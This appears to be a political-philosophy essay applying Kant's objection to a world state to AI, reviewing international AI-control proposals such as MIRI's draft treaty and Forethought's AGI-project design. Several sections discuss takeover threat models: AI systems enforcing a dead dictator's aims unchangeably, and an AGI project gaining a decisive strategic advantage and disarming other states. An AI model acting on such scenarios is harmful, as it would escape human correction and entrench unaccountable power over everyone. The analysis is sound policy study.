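Fang accepts that technology can solve the problem of governing a very large territory, but he doubts that it can give the public the motive to oppose its rulers. In support, he cites Kant's claim in his lectures on ethics that someone who tries to be a friend to all humanity will "dissipate his inclination through its excessive generality" (27:673). Fang also cites Tocqueville's observation that a despot does not need his subjects' help or love, provided they have no wish to run the state themselves.

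AI might still help with one of Fang's worries, that people cannot see how laws written for the whole world affect them. An AI assistant could tell a farmer that a new rule on global credit will cost him a tenth of his income and show him which clause is responsible. That would give him the information Fang thinks he lacks, but he would still be one person among eight billion and might reasonably conclude that protesting was not worth his time.

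Experiments show that AI can improve political debate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a disputed political question. The system drafted statements that the group might accept, then revised them in response to members' criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together.

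*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), an American experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, paired more than 1,500 people who disagreed about gun control. An AI system suggested more courteous wording to some of them before they sent their messages. Their partners had a higher opinion of the conversation and were more willing to respect the opposing side, but people's views on gun policy didn't change.

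Neither experiment resolves Fang's doubt that enough people would take part, because the researchers recruited the participants. The results do suggest that AI could help a world public, if one formed, hold better discussions than eight billion strangers might otherwise manage.

AI may also struggle to represent minorities on a global scale. Tessler and colleagues found that their system took account of minority objections, but it worked with only a few people at a time. The political scientist Daniel Berliner, quoted in the Knight essay, thinks that AI is good at grouping millions of public comments into broad themes but poor at spotting the rare comment that reveals a problem nobody had considered. If he is right, a world government that relied on summaries of its citizens' views could miss a few hundred villagers ruined by a new rule. A newer system that read every comment individually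 might notice them, but officials would still have to care about so few people among billions.

AI could also take part in politics on behalf of people who don't bother. Each citizen might have an agent that reads new laws and files objections when they harm him. This might improve the laws, but it would be a poor substitute for the safeguard Kant had in mind, which depends on a ruler expecting angry people to oppose him. A ruler would learn little about whether anyone would oppose him from a million objections written by software for people who have never read them.

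### A despotism that doesn't collapse

Kant predicted that a soulless despotism would decline into anarchy (8:367). This decline would also limit how long the despotism could last, though he does not say so. If laws kept their force at any distance, that limit might disappear.

A defender of a world state could claim that AI answers Kant's objection by keeping such a state from falling apart. Kant held that any legal order is better than none, so a universal monarchy that lasted might seem preferable to a world of separate states that can go to war.

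This reply fails because Kant tolerates bad states only because of the prospect that they will reform. A despotism that had destroyed "the seeds of good" would have no prospect of reform, and if AI kept it from collapsing, its subjects could not start again either. Anarchy is terrible, but people who survive it can found new states. Kant did not draw this inference, and it depends on his doubtful premise that despotism destroys whatever would allow its subjects to reform it.

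AI could also remove a ruler's need to govern through other people, which Kant thought made monarchies reformable. As Fang explains, a single ruler in Kant's time could not govern alone, so he had to rely on other people and give them general rules. Even if the rules began only as his private wishes, publishing them made his power more regular and opened the way to further reform. An assembled people could decide every case directly without such rules, which is why Kant thought it harder to turn a democracy without separate powers into a republic.

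A ruler with obedient AI officials could also decide every case directly. If he changed his mind, every office in the world would act on the new decision within an hour. He would not need published rules that his subjects could learn and cite against him. Such a state would be despotic in Kant's sense, because the same person would make the laws and carry them out.

AI could also restrain a world government. Engineers could build AI officials that apply only published laws and refuse private orders, even from the head of government. Such officials would bring a state closer to the separation of powers than human officials usually do. But the separation would depend on who could change the AI officials' instructions, and it would not be real if one office could rewrite them in secret.

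### How a regime might become permanent

Past tyrannies have often been short. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and the Nazis ruled Germany for twelve. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to help others, identifies three things that have brought such regimes down: war with other states, resistance at home and the death of the dictator. It considers how AI could weaken each of these checks and produce "stable totalitarianism", a totalitarian regime that lasts for centuries or longer. That would be an extreme case of lock-in, in which a state of affairs becomes very hard to change.

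A world state would, by definition, have no foreign enemies. 80,000 Hours mentions this as a reason to worry about a tyrant who took over a world government without conquest. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks fear of catastrophes, including those from AI, could lead governments to accept surveillance that would make such a takeover easier.

Resistance at home has often succeeded because soldiers and police refused to fire on crowds. Current AI does not remove this check. In the October 2026 issue of the *Journal of Democracy*, Lian writes that seeing is not the same as enforcing, and that an autocrat's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. Armed robots that obeyed orders would remove the check, but no dictator yet has a robot force that could replace his police. A regime that no longer needed its people's labour would also have less to fear from strikes.

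Kant used succession to show what goes wrong under a good despot, noting that Marcus Aurelius left the empire to Commodus. A dictator with advanced AI might not need an heir. He could put an AI system in charge of the army and the police and instruct it to keep pursuing his aims after his death. Several copies of the system could constantly check one another to prevent accidental changes to the instructions, as computers do when they correct errors in stored files.

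Preserving even a kind ruler's aims this way would be bad. Marcus Aurelius ruled an empire that depended on slavery. An AI system that had faithfully followed his policies since his death in 180 would have spared Rome the rule of his son Commodus, but it would also have kept slavery in place until today.

Rapid technological progress could make lock-in more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI systems that do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human institutions kept learning at their usual pace. Kant expected reform to take generations. If a new world authority gained powerful enforcement systems in its first ten years, a flaw in its constitution might become permanent before most people noticed it.

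One good reason to doubt all this is that the dictator's instructions would need interpreting. Copies of the AI that check one another can preserve the wording for a thousand years, but they cannot settle what it means in circumstances he never imagined. If he had ordered the AI to protect "the purity of the nation", it would sooner or later have to decide what that meant for people who had mixed ancestry or lived on another planet. If it were free to interpret the order, it could drift away from his aims, and if it applied the order rigidly, it could make disastrous mistakes.

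A dictator would also have to trust the system, because if he handed an army to an AI that didn't follow instructions reliably, he could lose power to it. This might deter a cautious dictator, but if one went ahead and lost control, his subjects would live under a machine that nobody controlled. While the dictator lived, the engineers with access to the system's instructions would also be a danger to him, since any of them might be able to turn it against him.

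80,000 Hours roughly estimates a less than 1% chance of stable totalitarianism over about the next century. Even if a dictator had the technology and tried to entrench himself, it estimates he would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding. Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. These estimates are little more than informed guesses, and 80,000 Hours invites readers to substitute their own numbers.

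Its estimate is low partly because it assumes the rest of the world would resist any dictator who tried to make his rule permanent. That assumption suits a world of many states, but if a tyrant captured a world state, no foreign government would exist to resist him. His chance of making his rule permanent would then be higher than 5%, though nobody has a good way to say by how much.

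## Which proposals for international control of AI come close to a world state?

Proposals for international control of AI range from a common form for reporting accidents to the permanent surveillance of everyone on earth. Kant's objection to a world state concerns who may decide for states that disagree and who can force them to comply, not how strict the rules are. If a group of states banned a technology completely and each government enforced the ban at home, they would transfer hardly any power to a higher authority. They would transfer much more by accepting even a mild safety rule from an office whose orders no government could refuse.

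### Shared standards

The proposal with the widest support among governments would transfer very little power to an international body. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. In it, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission ask companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

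Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore are among the signatories. The United States, China and India did not sign, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion article from the same month. The statement binds nobody, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Enikos' *AI* reports that Stubb would personally like a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but wants to keep the choice open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because it belongs to the UN.

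An institution that convenes states resembles the congress Kant recommended in 1797, where delegates bring their disputes and any member may leave. Its results would depend on what governments chose to do. Some supporters of the UN prefer this kind of institution. In *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, published in the Mail & Guardian, Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah defends seven measures that a UN advisory body proposed in 2024, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund, as an alternative to "a cumbersome world regulator".

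On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced the Paris Call for AI safety. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) names six signatory states: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Five of them had also backed the September statement. Britain, Japan and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but Britain, Japan and the United States are not among the six. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed too. Developers promise to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation and build ways to shut their models down.

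The signatories reject the idea of a single controller, holding that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The French communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026), and the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

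### Inspection and limits on computing power

The Indian Express article proposes a few rules that would be binding from the outset. Developers would have to submit any model trained with more than an agreed amount of computation to independent tests before release, report serious incidents to an international registry within a fixed period, announce large training runs in advance and show that they can suspend a dangerous system. The article cites the UN's record on cyber security as the reason to make these rules mandatory. A UN group of government experts set out 11 norms of responsible state behaviour in 2015, but the norms remain voluntary and attackers still hit critical infrastructure.

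On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body with a narrower task. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, it would set standards for containing AI systems with hacking abilities and keep a registry of security incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. A few days earlier, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the EU's existing AI law was sufficient against rogue systems.

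An inspector who can stop a project has far more power than one who can only report on it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would require developers to accept audits above a threshold of computing power. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would oversee the audits and could pause a project whose risks were unacceptable. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, would prohibit training above a fixed limit, which leaves less to anyone's judgement.

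Under any such scheme, members must decide who votes on the inspectors' findings. An article in IPS Journal by a former OECD official recommends an independent technical body, like the one that serves the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. Members of the convention approve assessments of each country by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block the result alone. This arrangement gives no one military power, and a government that dislikes a finding suffers mainly embarrassment.

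### A ban without a regulator

The non-profit ControlAI campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. In an earlier brief, it asked states to turn their AI safety institutes into independent national regulators with authority over models above certain computing thresholds. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, now wants governments to forbid superintelligence at home and prevent anyone else from building it. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that this "does not mean a global regulator". He proposes bilateral agreements between strong countries, which would use their control of the chip supply to verify compliance.

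Writing in Persuasion, Miotti lists export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as ways to deter a state outside the group. He thinks inspection is feasible because one company in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company builds the machines needed to make them.

This plan gives very little power to any body above states, but a good deal to the states that control the chips. If the coalition accused an outside country of training a forbidden system and the country denied it, the coalition would decide the matter itself, because no common judge exists. Kant would recognise this as a state of nature that contains a strong alliance. The coalition would have a better claim than Carson's great powers, which wanted to force others under a common government, because it would only stop a dangerous act. But if its intelligence services made an honest mistake,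 the accused country would have nowhere to take its evidence.

The campaign has had more success in parliaments than with governments. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026, and more than 70 parliamentarians soon asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it. In the US, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced similar legislation. At the Paris meeting in November, Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and promised to raise AI at the G20 in 2027, where Britain wants to advance international standards, but neither step would ban superintelligence.

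### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, has drafted the full text of its proposed ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles that would halt the advance of AI, perhaps for decades, until people know how to build superintelligence safely.

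The proposed limits on training are based on the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission, and larger ones would be illegal. That limit is lower than what companies have already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which gives inspectors time to notice. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models.

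Limits on chips would fail if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run small enough to need no permission would match one that is illegal today. Their proposal would therefore also restrict research on better training methods and more efficient chips, and member states could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish the prohibited kinds. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and auditors from the two countries would be stationed in selected organisations.

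The United States and China would run the treaty as the initial members of an Executive Council. They would decide by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that administers the rules. Other states could join the treaty, and the Council could admit some of them to its own membership. If a Brazilian university wanted to train a medium-sized model, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and approve in writing. Brazil could suggest amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them, and the Council's own amendments would take effect as soon as its members agreed.

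The treaty creates no army and leaves enforcement to its members. A member with credible evidence that any country, even one that never signed, is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage computers, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb data centres. It must publish its reasons, stop once the threat has ended, and take no territory. The Council reviews the attack afterwards. Rule-making would therefore be highly centralised, but force would remain with whichever states were strong enough to use it, and an attacker would at first judge for itself whether its attack was justified.

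Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing was ready for this in 2025. The early steps they recommend include hotlines between the two governments. According to the IPS Journal article, the two countries are reportedly working on an emergency mechanism, which is much closer to a hotline than to a joint Council.

### Policing everyone

MIRI's research ban is meant partly to avoid a worse kind of control. If training took little enough computing power, people could train dangerous AI on a home computer, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor all home computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered that situation in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

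Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn technologies that are mostly beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if making a nuclear bomb had been as easy as baking sand in a microwave. He hypothesises that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones.

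The argument is that if only one person in a million would use such a bomb, about 8,000 people would still do so. Punishing them afterward could not protect anyone, so police everywhere would have to stop attacks before they happened.

To show what this might take, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police. Each state could in theory run such a system itself. But any state that refused or failed would put all the others at risk, so Bostrom adds that the world would need governance effective enough to make every state run one.

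Bostrom does not recommend building this now. The hypothesis may be false, and he recognises that such surveillance could serve a tyrant. Like police software that hunts for rare dissidents, it would also flag many innocent people. A system that judged 99% of the world's population correctly would wrongly flag about 80 million. Many of the threats Bostrom describes might have less drastic remedies, such as restricting the materials or developing defences, and nobody can know in advance that a given invention has none. Still, his example shows that the case for a world police would be strongest if anyone could make a weapon that nobody could defend against.

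### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The United States once offered to put nuclear energy, its most dangerous technology, under an international authority. A group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal reported in March 1946 that inspection alone could not keep nuclear energy peaceful, because inspectors would have to catch programmes that governments wanted to hide. The group proposed an authority that would own or manage the uranium mines and the dangerous plants, and would spread the plants among countries. If a state seized the plants on its soil, the others would know at once and have time to respond.

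Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946. He added "condign punishment" for violators and demanded that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, control would come later, and the veto would stay. On 31 December the commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto blocked further progress in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

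The Baruch Plan failed for several reasons. It would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs, and Moscow expected the authority to have a majority friendly to Washington. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and historians disagree about whether any terms would have changed his mind. The American military also tested two bombs at Bikini in July 1946, during the negotiations. Acheson later wrote that the punishment clause added nothing useful and was almost certain to put the Soviet Union off. He was right that it added nothing useful, because without a veto the other states could have voted to punish a great power but would still have had to fight it.

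MIRI's draft avoids two of these problems. Each of the two leading powers keeps its veto, and all members declare their chips within the same 120 days. Under the 1946 plan the leading country would have disarmed last, whereas MIRI asks today's leader to stop immediately, and Scher and colleagues admit that this gives up the American lead. But the veto could also protect a country that breaks the agreement. A surprise inspection needs the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its spies.

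### Who would hold which powers

| Proposal | Who makes the rules | Who inspects | Who punishes | Who holds the chips and models | Can members leave? | Is there an appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 statement | Each state, with coordinated standards | Independent evaluators | Nobody internationally | Companies | Yes, at any time | No, but nothing binds |
| Binding rules in The Indian Express | UN members | Independent evaluators | Not settled | Companies | Not settled | Not settled |
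| ControlAI's ban | Each state, and agreements between states | Member states | Member states, with sanctions and export controls | Companies, under national law | Not settled, but outsiders face sanctions | No common court |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The US and China by consensus | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Any member, by force if necessary | Existing owners, in monitored sites | Yes, after giving up large chip clusters | Complaint to the Council, no court |
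| Baruch Plan (nuclear) | An international authority | The authority | The Security Council, without a veto | The authority owns or manages dangerous materials and plants | Not settled | Not settled |
| Bostrom's preventive policing | States or a global body | Monitoring stations that watch everyone | Police, before any attack | Private owners, under surveillance | No | None described |

### The four tests

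MIRI's draft treaty formally passes the exit test, but leaving would be very hard in practice. A state may leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but during that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines. A country whose banks and hospitals depended on its own AI systems would struggle to do this. Other members may still attack it later if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues make the terms this strict because a state that left freely could do what the treaty exists to prevent. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb despite sanctions. The draft therefore has to make up for its exit terms on the other tests.

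The draft treaty separates powers less well than the Security Council in some respects. The same two governments set the limits, send the inspectors, hear complaints and decide whether a member has broken the treaty. They restrain each other, the kind of check Deudney wants, but no other member can restrain them both. A Council with more members would help, as would the OECD's rule that the country under review cannot block a finding. The draft keeps courts, money and armies under the control of separate states, so one office could not seize them all.

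A state may contest a decision by raising it first with the state concerned, which must explain itself within five days, and then with the Council. This helps in a dispute between two small countries, but a complaint against the United States or China goes to a body where the accused state has a veto. Companies and researchers have no international court to appeal to. They could still go to national or regional courts, as Yassin Kadi went to the European Union's, and those courts might strike down the measures that put a Council decision into effect. The September statement and the Paris Call are not binding, so they need no appeals process.

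The best argument for the draft treaty is that people can lift a mistaken ban, after some delay to useful inventions, but might never be able to correct the mistake of building a superintelligence. The technical body's head can change a limit in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. However, the treaty has no end date, and if the limits turned out to be far too strict, either the United States or China could keep them in force alone. The sanctions on Iraq lasted for years in the same way. An expiry date would prevent this, but it would also let one government end the ban by refusing to renew it.

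### Is any of them a world state?

The September statement and the Paris Call clearly do not propose a world state, or even a world authority. ControlAI's coalition isn't one either, though the difference might matter little to a country under its sanctions.

MIRI's draft is harder to classify. It could be called a world state because it claims authority over countries that never signed, allows force against them and lets its rules be changed without the consent of most members. Wendt's definition of a world state requires little more than a binding procedure for decisions about force, and it allows the use of national armies. If AI became the main source of military power, control over AI would also determine who could defend themselves, which is Caranti's worry about sovereignty.

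However, the Council would have no soldiers, taxes, courts or citizens, and its members would keep their own laws on nearly everything else. It does not fit Rawls's definition of a world government, a single regime with the powers that central governments normally exercise. The draft also lets individual states decide to attack and reviews the decision only afterwards, whereas a state in Wendt's sense would decide before any attack. The arguments against calling the Council a world state are stronger as long as its limits apply only to superintelligence. But they show only that it would not be a universal monarchy. It could still be despotic by Kant's test if two governments, acting in agreement, both made the laws and carried them out, just as a single government could.

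The Baruch Plan went further towards a state of states, though only for atomic energy. Its authority would have owned the dangerous plants, and the Security Council could have punished any member by majority vote, but the plan provided no armed force of its own. Bostrom's policing would come closest to a world state. Each country might keep its own officers and monitoring stations, but someone would have to force governments to keep their citizens wearing the tags, and that power would reach into every home in the world.

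## Could an authority with a narrow AI mandate grow into a world government?

No government has yet backed an AI authority that resembles a world state, but institutions can outgrow the tasks their founders gave them. An AI authority might do so over decades, if officials, judges and frightened governments kept stretching its mandate. It might also do so within a year or two, even with no change to its treaty, if it came to hold AI so capable that no member could make it obey.

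### How coal and steel became the European Union

In 1952 six countries, including France and West Germany, put their coal and steel industries under the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, which could tax producers, fine them and, in a crisis, limit their output. The Community grew into the European Union, which now has 27 members, an elected parliament, a currency that most members share, and laws that national courts must apply even when they conflict with national law.

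Part of the growth came from what the political scientist Ernst Haas, in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), called spillover. Governments that pool one task find they can't do it properly without pooling related tasks. State railways could undermine a common market in coal by charging more to carry foreign coal, so the High Authority had to deal with freight rates. An AI authority that limited training runs would face the same pressure. It would have to count chips and then monitor the factories that make them. If new training methods needed so few chips that counting them became useless, it would have to supervise research, as MIRI's draft treaty would do from the start.

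Judges found further powers in the founding treaties. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1963 that citizens could rely on the treaty in national courts, and in 1964 that Community law prevailed over national law, though the treaty stated neither rule. Governments also stretched the treaty, using an article that let them act unanimously to pursue its aims where the treaty gave them no specific power. In the 1970s they based environmental laws partly on this article, although no treaty gave them powers over the environment until 1987.

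The mandate widened again during the pandemic emergency. In 2020, the members allowed the European Commission to borrow up to €750 billion on their joint behalf, although Germany and several other governments had long resisted joint borrowing. The members called it a one-off measure, with repayments running until 2058.

Even so, the Union is not a state. It has no army, its police agency can't arrest anyone, and its ordinary budget is about 1% of its members' national income. Every member must agree to any change in the treaties. The original six members signed a treaty for a common army in 1952, but the French parliament rejected it two years later. Britain left the Union in 2020. The founders had also wanted growth. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, presented the coal and steel plan in 1950 as a first step towards a European federation. The Union is good evidence that a narrow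 body can grow a great deal when its members want it to, but much weaker evidence that one could grow against their wishes.

Kant hoped that a league would grow by consent, so growth alone would not have troubled him, but he would have asked who agreed to each step. In 2005 French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution. EU governments then put most of its contents into the Lisbon Treaty, which the French and Dutch parliaments ratified without another referendum. Each government signed freely, but gradual integration had gone further than those voters had approved.

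The United States, Kant's example of an indissoluble union, also began as a league, and it changed much faster. In 1787 Congress asked delegates from the states only to revise the Articles of Confederation. They wrote a new constitution instead and let nine of the thirteen states bring it into force, although the Articles required all thirteen to approve any change. But those states shared a language, a legal tradition and a recent war against the same enemy, and the members of a worldwide AI authority would not.

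### Inspectors and emergency laws

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a better comparison for an AI inspectorate. Under the safeguards agreements of the 1970s, its inspectors mainly checked the nuclear material that governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. The agency's board then adopted some remedies on its existing authority, such as taking environmental samples where inspectors could already go. Other remedies needed new consent, so in 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol that each state may accept or decline.

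A state that accepts the protocol must report on much more of its nuclear industry and let inspectors into undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice. About 140 states have done so. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have not. Iran applied the protocol for some years without ratifying it, but stopped in 2021. The agency can now see far more than it could in 1990, but it still cannot punish states and refers serious cases to the UN Security Council. An AI inspectorate that missed a secret training run would probably grow in the same way, with more intrusive visits after each scandal. The inspected states would find this unpleasant, but it would not make the inspectors a government.

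The Security Council went further on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when it adopted resolution 1373. The resolution orders every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. Until then the Council had mostly given orders about a particular country or conflict. Resolution 1373 was in effect a worldwide law with no end date, and it took many of its duties from a treaty that only a few states had ratified. In April 2004, resolution 1540 similarly required all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups.

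After a serious AI disaster, the Council could order every state to license large training runs. It could do this in an evening, without asking any parliament. Of the slow cases, this comes closest to what Kant warned against, because fifteen states would make the law for about 180 others. But a single veto would prevent it, and the Council depends on national governments to carry out its orders. Many have been slow to carry out resolution 1540, and the Council has made few general laws since that resolution, mostly on terrorism.

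There is not yet much of a global AI authority that could grow into a world government. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that at a summit in Barbados in November 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. At the same summit, the French president said that 18 heads of state and government had now signed the voluntary Paris Call, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a similar proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to use their combined markets as leverage. Either plan would turn a voluntary text into something close to law for any company that wanted to sell in the participating countries.

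### Bodies that shrank or lost members

Hundreds of intergovernmental organisations exist, and the European Union is well known partly because it is so unusual. Intelsat is more typical. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964 to own and run a single global communications satellite system. The system reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's later decline, as it began to face competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s.

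Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and a rule against price discrimination required it to cut them in poor countries too. The rich members lost interest, and the end of the Cold War removed a reason Washington had for courting poorer countries with satellites. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

Sometimes a powerful member weakens an international body because it has expanded its powers. The United States complained for years that judges on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body were creating obligations that members had never accepted. It blocked the appointment of new judges, and since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few to hear a case. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In January 2026 he ordered the country's withdrawal from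 66 other international bodies, including the UN climate convention.

These cases make slow growth into a world government look unlikely, at least while the strongest states can still leave. An AI authority would need American participation more than any other country's, and the United States has been the quickest to leave. The authority is more likely to fail by losing its strongest member and continuing to govern the weak ones.

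### The argument that the first AGI project would become a world government

An authority could grow quickly without spillover or judges. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Their *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) argues for fast growth from three premises.

1. The governing board of the first project to build AGI decides what instructions its AI follows, including when the instructions are unclear or someone wants to change them.
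2. An intelligence explosion follows, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and AGI quickly leads to superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage unless others stop it quickly.
4. The board can then settle what happens in the world, so it is a world government whatever its treaty calls it.

The premise about the board assumes that engineers can make AI follow instructions. Even if they can, a treaty could require the AI to refuse certain orders from the board. But as with AI officials, whoever can correct the AI's instructions can also remove that limit.

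The board might also control less than its title suggests, because other people would run the machines. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. An international board with its data centres in America could be in the same position. The host government or the engineers might then hold the power that the argument assigns to the board.

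The intelligence explosion is the least certain premise. Forethought considers it fairly likely, but also describes a future in which bottlenecks severely slow progress, competitors catch up and governments adapt to AGI without much trouble. Research needs chips to run experiments, and adding a million AI researchers does not add chips. How far the project pulls ahead depends on how fast progress becomes, how long it lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders, and nobody knows any of these yet. A companion proposal describes how to design such a project, but its author has since become more hesitant about it, partly because he now gives more weight to a fairly muted explosion driven by software alone.

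MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate a decisive advantage with a scenario they call speculative, in which a project automates more than 99% of the economy, quickly builds an army and disarms every other military power without bloodshed. To disarm a nuclear state, the project would have to find its submarines or disable its chain of command, and a single failure could be fatal. It would also have to build factories before it had an army, and in the meantime other states could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until the project shared its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But a government might hesitate to risk nuclear war over a project that still promised to share its benefits, and by the time the government was sure of the danger, it might no longer have any means of threatening the project.

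If each of the three premises had a 50% chance of being true and they were independent, the conclusion would have a one in eight chance of being true. But a faster explosion makes a decisive advantage more likely, so the premises are not independent, and someone who gave each one a 50% chance should put the chance of the conclusion higher than one in eight. That is a large risk to accept when founding an institution, though it is far from a prediction that the conclusion is true.

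The argument also depends on who builds the AI. Forethought thinks a private company is least likely to become a world government, because its own state starts out much stronger and can seize it. International control would make a dictatorship by one country less likely, but a group of governments would be the hardest to stop. It would have more military power than any one country, could contain the whole supply chain for chips, and would leave fewer strong states outside to resist it.

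All of this applies less strongly to a body that only inspects. An inspectorate does not write the AI's instructions or own the models, so if an intelligence explosion took place in a laboratory it inspected, the laboratory would hold the resulting power. But inspectors may need very capable AI to test very capable AI, and an inspectorate that kept such a system would start to resemble a builder. Inspectors could avoid this by testing models at the developer's site and keeping no copies. The difference could also blur if an inspectorate could switch off every large data centre, because it could then make demands that had nothing to do with safety.

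### The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a design and a draft treaty for an authority that would build AGI. Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join later.

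The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and then superintelligence, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Members could not train models with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's approval. Countries that stayed out but kept to the same limit would count as "in good standing" and would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The members would shut all other countries out of trade in AI.

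The design aims at a temporary monopoly, which would let the project slow down at dangerous moments without losing a race. This is a serious advantage, but it also makes fast growth more plausible, since larger training runs and a ban on rivals are good ways to create a decisive lead. If that lead appeared, the promise to respect other countries' sovereignty would be as unenforceable as the powerful neighbour's promise that worried Wendt.

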